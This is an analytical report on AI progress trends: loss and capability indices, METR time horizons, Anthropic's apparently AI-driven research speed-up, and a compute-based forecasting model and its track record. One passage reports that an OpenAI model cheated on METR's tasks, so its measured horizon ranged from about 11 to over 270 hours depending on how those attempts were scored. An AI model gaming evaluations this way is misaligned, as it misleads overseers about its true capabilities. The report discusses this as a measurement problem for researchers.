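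For each base model, a reader would need the pretraining compute, the date training ended and the loss per character on more than one kind of text. A few models trained with old methods and large amounts of compute would then let the reader distinguish between the rows of the table.

### Capability scores over the same period

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two capability measures, the ECI and MCI, don't break theirs. If OpenAI's models had suddenly become much better, their capability scores should have shown it. To explain the gap, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they produce while reasoning. It presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

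For example, a better base model might add 10 points to a score. But if the model gains 8 fewer points from long reasoning than its predecessor did, the score rises by only 2, even though the loss has fallen sharply. Gains from reinforcement learning could also have slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up, which would leave the overall rate of improvement unchanged.

The ECI scores published by Epoch AI allow a rough check on OpenAI's main models. The scores rose 13.4 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 13.5 points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Starting from o1 instead of o1-mini lowers the first rate to 10.8 (own calculation), which would mean a modest acceleration. Either way, the change is far smaller than a factor of seven. But July is only five months after the bend, and much of the fall in loss came later.

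### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up in the ECI. The best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so they can't have caused a change in April of that year. Either the fitted date is several months too early or something else started the acceleration. The date may be too early because the index was flat just before it. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months.

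The size of the acceleration also depends on whether the earlier trend begins before that flat stretch. Each rate in the table is the rise in the best score divided by the time between two models, with April 2024 taken as the start of the acceleration. From then until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose 16.6 points a year. The rates are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's scores.

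| First model in the trend | Release | Points per year to April 2024 | Acceleration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 7.9 | 2.1× |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 4.2 | 4.0× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.4 | 12× |

A fitted line would depend less on the first model than these simple divisions do, but an analyst who starts from GPT-4 would still mostly measure the recovery from a pause.

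In its main test, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve rather than relying on one bend. These included a straight line, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI used each curve to predict scores up to six months after the data it was fitted to. It repeated the test to see whether the choice of models mattered, using only record-setting models, the main releases of three developers, and two kinds of daily series.

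On three of the four measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Performance jumped with reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact shape. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, which covers unusual machine-learning tasks and allows only five attempts and no external tools. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly test mathematics and programming, where developers can easily reward correct answers. This supports the view that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, but progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

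### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unlike the OpenAI series, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on internal company data. Cotra (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, although she didn't work on it or see the unredacted version. Progress on Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI, was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous year. METR concluded that several causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI automation is probably by far the main reason it continues.

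The public can't check that conclusion, because the report leaves out METR's reasons for crediting AI and the redactions cover most of the evidence its authors found most informative. The report does say METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This information, which is missing for OpenAI, narrows the possible explanations to better methods and whatever produced them.

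Cotra works out how much AI would have to help researchers for METR's explanation to be true. Compute grew no faster than before, so the whole acceleration had to come from better methods. If methods normally contribute between half and two thirds of growth in effective compute, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double that growth (own calculation), which agrees with her estimate. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she gets a factor of 4 to 9 at the start, and perhaps 10 now that the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The match gives some support to METR's explanation, but it depends on assumed weights and on people's impressions of their own productivity.

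Some of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report favour other causes. Two named hiring as the most important factor or one of the top two, and another preferred a factor unrelated to AI that was withheld from the public version (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

dprkay also redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. Mythos is a family of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. If the trend has a one-off jump when Mythos arrives, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier slope instead of about double. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, makes it 1.69 times. Without Mythos, the recent rise is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models alone. dprkay points out that both trends can't continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones, and suspects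 that they are catching up by learning from Mythos.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) compares Anthropic with OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good and so should speed up its research by a similar amount. Token use by OpenAI's researchers rose about 900 per cent from July to November, and the code written per person also rose sharply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is evidence against a large speed-up, but not strong evidence, because a shortage of compute can limit the number of experiments even while AI helps researchers choose better ones.

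### One speed-up at each developer

The 2024 acceleration and Anthropic's recent one may have the same cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that the industry's 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Each company therefore had one acceleration, and Anthropic's could have come later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

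Epoch AI's scores broadly support the timing (own calculations):

| Developer | First and last model | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11.1 |
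| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 13.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 |

The size of Anthropic's acceleration is less certain. Ending with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, reduces the last rate to 18.0 points a year. OpenAI's rate also depends on which models are compared. Its scores rose 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 (own calculation). This looks like a second acceleration in large part because GPT-5 Pro scored barely higher than the ordinary GPT-5 had two months earlier.

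A pooled trend of the best models hides these differences, because a developer affects it only by taking the lead. Between the first reasoning models and June 2026, every record on the index came from OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic could speed up for months without changing the industry's trend. The pooled trend can also speed up when a faster rival overtakes a slow leader, even if neither company has changed its pace.

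Late adoption of reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR's conclusion is consistent with it. The two explanations differ on why the faster pace continued. If reinforcement learning is the whole cause, Anthropic's rate of improvement should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI help is the main cause and keeps growing, the rate should rise further, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. The public scores cover too little time to decide between the two.

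### The order in which to test the explanations

When an output trend bends, an analyst should start with explanations that would make the later tests unnecessary.

1. **Check the measurement.** Score old and new models again on the same fresh text or tasks, in units that don't depend on the tokenizer. If the bend disappears, there is nothing further to explain.
2. **Refit the trend.** Move the break, drop each model in turn, start from an earlier model and allow a jump as well as a change of slope. A bend that depends on one model or one starting date is too weak to support a claim about its cause.
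3. **Separate the developers.** A bend at one company suggests a cause inside that company. Simultaneous bends at several point to something they share, such as a new generation of chips or a change in the benchmarks.
4. **Compare with a different output.** A second measure with different tasks can show whether the gain is general. If loss bends and capability doesn't, the analyst should explain the loss and not claim that AI progress as a whole accelerated.
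5. **Plot the output against physical compute.** If the new models continue the old relationship, extra compute is enough to explain the bend. This test comes before any claim about research, because better methods are whatever compute leaves unexplained.
6. **Find out when researchers discovered the methods.** Retraining models with old methods at the new scale measures the improvement, and internal records can date it. Discoveries spread evenly over two years suggest a backlog, while a cluster of recent ones suggests that research itself became faster.
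7. **Test whether AI caused the faster research.** Compare randomly assigned teams with older and newer AI tools, and account for hiring and experimental compute. An analyst who starts here could credit AI with a training run that OpenAI had merely postponed.

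## Forecasting outputs from a projected path of inputs

Forecasters usually project the time horizon by extending its past trend. To allow for slower growth in compute, Whitfill and colleagues instead forecast the horizon from projected compute. An older interactive model from Epoch AI took a similar approach. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI (AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution) by comparing the compute such AI might require with projections of investment, hardware and algorithmic progress.

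Larger investments take longer to turn into working chips, which is one reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that a developer investing less than $30 million in compute can rent it almost at once. An investment of about $3 billion requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At about $300 billion, chipmakers would have to build a new factory, which takes four to five years.

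### Two equations

The forecast starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50 per cent time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is an unspecified function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is Jones's equation with experimental compute, E, as the only research input.

In the steps below, growth means growth of the logarithm, so 4× a year is twice the growth of 2× a year. Let ε be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. The first equation then gives:

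growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

When compute grows steadily, the second equation settles into a pattern where:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting the second result into the first gives:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model ε must have been constant. That makes F a power law and horizon growth proportional to compute growth. A forecaster can find the whole multiplier by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, without knowing ε, λ or β. For OpenAI the two rates were nearly the same. If compute growth halves, the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 14.

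The result depends on six assumptions:

1. Better methods act exactly like extra training compute, by the same factor at every scale.
2. Experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference.
3. Efficiency growth adjusts immediately when compute growth changes.
4. Training and experiments keep their shares of R&D compute.
5. F remains a power law for horizons far longer than any in the data.
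6. OpenAI's spending follows the company's own projections to 2030 and then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate, while FLOP per dollar improves at its 2018–2025 rate.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, is contestable. They defend the third by arguing that efficiency growth adjusts with a half-life of months when compute is growing fast. But the adjustment takes longer when compute grows slowly. If λ is 0.6 and compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year, half of the resulting fall in efficiency growth takes about a year (own calculation). The formula therefore makes a slowdown take effect too early.

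### The test on Llama and Qwen models

A constant ε implies that, among models trained with the same methods, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that the slope should be the same for different sets of methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families.

They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. For the Llama models, they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. The regression covered 30 data points, each pairing a model with a benchmark. It gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used the same slope for all of them. That shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

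The horizons flattened among the largest models. This could be because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same pretraining loss, according to the Chinchilla formula. The shared-slope R² rose to 0.949. The elasticity was about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long (own calculation).

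This is reasonable evidence that more compute lengthens horizons when methods stay fixed, over a range of about four orders of magnitude. It is less precise than evidence from 30 independent points would be, because several points come from the same model and share its peculiarities. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, since it covers only two families and some flattening remains. The test doesn't bear on the second equation, because neither family shows how researchers found its methods.

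Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to doubt an exact power law. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes the easier range may overstate how much a given amount of compute will lengthen horizons later.

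### Efficiency as a residual

The same elasticity, 0.454, gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year. The natural logarithm of 3.3 is about 1.19, and dividing that by 0.454 gives 2.62, the logarithm of 13.7. The horizon has therefore grown as if effective compute were growing 13.7× a year. If physical training compute grew 4× a year, the remaining 3.4× is algorithmic progress (own calculation).

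Using METR's data and matching compute estimates, Whitfill and colleagues find that efficiency grew about 3.5× a year. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 1.9× to 37× (own conversion from logarithms), so the agreement with the 3× from Ho and colleagues could easily be luck. The estimate is a residual, so it also depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.35 instead of 0.454, it would be 7.4× a year (own calculation).

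A fairer check predicts horizon growth from inputs alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5× in hardware, 2.5× in investment and 3× in algorithms to get 11.25×, which it rounds down to 10×. None of these factors comes from time horizons. With an elasticity of 0.454, 11.25× implies that the horizon doubles every 7.6 months, close to the measured seven. But the paper also cites an estimate of 6× for algorithms, which would shorten the doubling time to 5.9 months (own calculation). The check therefore supports little more than the rough size of the elasticity.

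### The forecasts under OpenAI's projected spending

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Using this projection, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

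We can check roughly where these dates come from. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reaching a working month, about 166 hours, takes 6.2 more doublings. At seven months each, about four would be complete by the start of 2028 and the rest by March 2029. For the other two to last until 2033, each has to take two and a half to three years (own calculation). In the proportional model, growth in R&D compute would have to fall to about a fifth of its old rate, from roughly 3.3× to 1.3× a year (own calculation), which is a much sharper slowdown than a halving.

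This also explains why harder milestones have longer delays. Each doubling that remains when the slowdown begins in 2028 takes about two years longer than on the old trend. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter than the 50 per cent one, so it has more doublings left to reach the same milestone.

In one appendix, the paper adds human researchers to the second equation and gives them about two thirds of the weight in research. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff numbers grow only 1.6× a year. If AI assistance made effective research labour grow 6.7× a year from the moment compute growth fell from 4× to 2×, the horizon would keep growing at the old rate, using the paper's other values (own calculation).

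Another appendix lets the elasticity fall as compute grows. The curve fits only slightly better, with an R² of 0.972 instead of 0.949, but the delay to one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. Thirty points from two families are not enough to determine which delay to expect.

### Evidence from data and conclusions from the model's form

Suppose efficiency had improved 3.4× a year regardless of compute. The historical trends would be the same, with compute growing 4× a year, effective compute growing 13.7× a year and the horizon doubling every seven months. If compute growth then fell to 2× a year, the horizon would double every 9.5 months. Its growth rate would fall by 26 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the compute-only model (own calculation).

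The Llama and Qwen test supports the first 26 points of that fall. The other 24 come from the second equation, which the test didn't cover.

| Conclusion | Main basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizons both grew roughly exponentially | Data, with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation |
| Models of the same family have longer horizons if they use more compute | Data from two families, with many horizons inferred |
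| Efficiency grew about 3.5× a year | A residual that depends on the elasticity |
| Halving compute growth halves horizon growth | The assumption that experiments alone drive algorithmic progress |
| One-month tasks arrive in 2033 | That assumption, a power law and OpenAI's spending projections |
| Harder milestones have longer delays | Arithmetic, for any slowdown that starts later |

### The record through late 2026

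Measurements from 2026 can show whether horizon growth has stayed in proportion to compute growth, but not whether the forecast of the slowdown's effect is right, because the slowdown isn't projected to start until about 2028.

Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon with a doubling every seven months gives about 4 hours in February 2026 and 10 hours in November (own calculation). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is above the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's November update, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, or a working week. The horizon had been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

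Faster growth in compute explains only part of this. OpenAI's spending on compute recently tripled each year, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, so the company's compute may have grown about 4.5× a year. If its R&D compute grew at the same rate, the proportional model predicts that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months and reaches 15 hours by November (own calculation). That is closer than 10 hours, but still less than half of what METR found.

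With the elasticity fixed at 0.454, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months requires effective compute to grow about 160× a year. If training compute grew 5×, efficiency must have grown 32× (own calculation). Because efficiency is calculated as a residual, it can be set to fit any horizon growth, so this calculation can't show that the model is wrong. The forecasting formula can fail, because it assumes a constant ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, and that ratio rose.

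Measurement might explain some of the gap. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. When METR revised its tasks early in 2026, it acknowledged that the change slightly altered the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026). Cheating by the model can matter even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The first and last differ by 4.6 doublings, or 32 months of progress on the old trend (own calculation).

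A more serious problem for the model is that AI itself seems to have become an input to research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original paper on the time horizon, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Davidson's conclusion about extra labour, drawn from the same assessment, also supports this view. If METR and Davidson are right, the assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress was already failing in 2026, at least at Anthropic.

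The 2033 date also now looks too late because a one-month horizon is only about two doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach one month in July 2027, and even at seven months per doubling, around the start of February 2028 (own calculation). OpenAI would reach that milestone before the slowdown had much effect, so most of the four-year delay disappears. A similar delay could still apply to much longer tasks.

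### Did forecasts from the date do better?

METR's original paper projected eight doublings from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, at 218 days each, to reach one-month tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release. It notes that long forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting level. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At 135 days, the same eight doublings take about three years (own calculation).

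He also describes a miss in the other direction. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was slower than that.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

| Forecast or scenario | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
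|---|---|---|
| Fast-progress scenario described by ryan_greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Seven-month doubling from GPT-5 (own calculation) | 10 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Seven-month trend adjusted for faster compute growth (own calculation) | 15 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
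| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

The record is too short to show that either method is generally better. The long-run trend was too slow for 2026 whether the forecaster used dates or compute. Cotra's January forecast did better than both because she allowed for the possibility that the trend had recently sped up.

These are also forecasts of a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually gave to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons he estimates from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so growth rates differ too. Part of the gap may come from his method, which converts ECI scores to horizons. Still, someone forecasting how much research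 a company can delegate to AI should use the company's own tasks as the output.

### When to use the date and when to use compute

Extrapolating from the date is the better choice for a short forecast when nobody expects compute growth to change. It doesn't require a theory of algorithmic progress or an estimate of a developer's R&D compute, which outsiders rarely know. A forecaster should show results for both the recent trend and the long-run one, because the choice between them can change the forecast more than refining the fit does.

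Compute is a better basis for a forecast than the date when compute growth is likely to depart from its trend, for example because of a funding shortage, a chip shortage or a cap on training. It is also better for forecasts many years ahead, since spending can't keep tripling indefinitely. Construction times help in choosing between the two. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for the next year or two can already be seen under construction. Forecasts further ahead depend on a guess about investment, which is explicit in a forecast from compute but hidden in one from the date.

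A forecaster who expects AI to take over much of the research needs a third input besides the date and compute, effective research labour, because neither of the other two captures the labour that the models themselves add.

### Ranges for a slowdown that has never happened

A statistical interval fitted to data from 2019–2025 describes the scatter around a trend while compute was growing steadily. It contains no information about how algorithmic progress responds when that growth slows. Adding more models from the same years would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the forecast for a slowdown more reliable.

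Fitting a curve that eventually levels off doesn't solve this. METR explains that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

It is better to give a separate forecast for each causal assumption. The table shows when the horizon at 50 per cent reliability would reach one month under each assumption, if it starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and compute growth immediately falls from 4× to 2× a year (own calculation).

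| Effect of the slowdown | If the horizon had been doubling every 3.6 months | If it had been doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour makes up for the missing compute | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Efficiency keeps growing at its previous rate | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| Horizon growth halves along with compute growth | February 2028 | April 2029 |

Changing either the row or the column can move the date by up to 14 months. Each date also needs its own range for measurement error. If the true starting horizon were 16 hours instead of 40, the dates in the first row would be five and nine months later, respectively (own calculation).

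A forecaster who wants one overall range has to assign a probability to each cell and should publish those probabilities as judgements. For example, the forecaster might give the first row 30 per cent, the second 40 and the third 30. Readers who think AI labour can't replace experiments could then change the weights and recalculate. If the forecaster published only the interval from July 2027 to April 2029, readers couldn't see the weights and might think the past data had produced the interval.

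Forecasters should also state the compute path they assume. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone citing that date should include the condition, because a reader who expects a slowdown needs a different forecast.

If compute growth slows, the first useful measurement will be how quickly efficiency improves afterwards. Researchers could measure this without using the horizon trend by retraining old and new methods at the same compute levels. If efficiency growth stayed steady for two years, that would favour the first two rows. If it slowed in proportion to compute growth, that would favour the third, provided research labour had kept growing.
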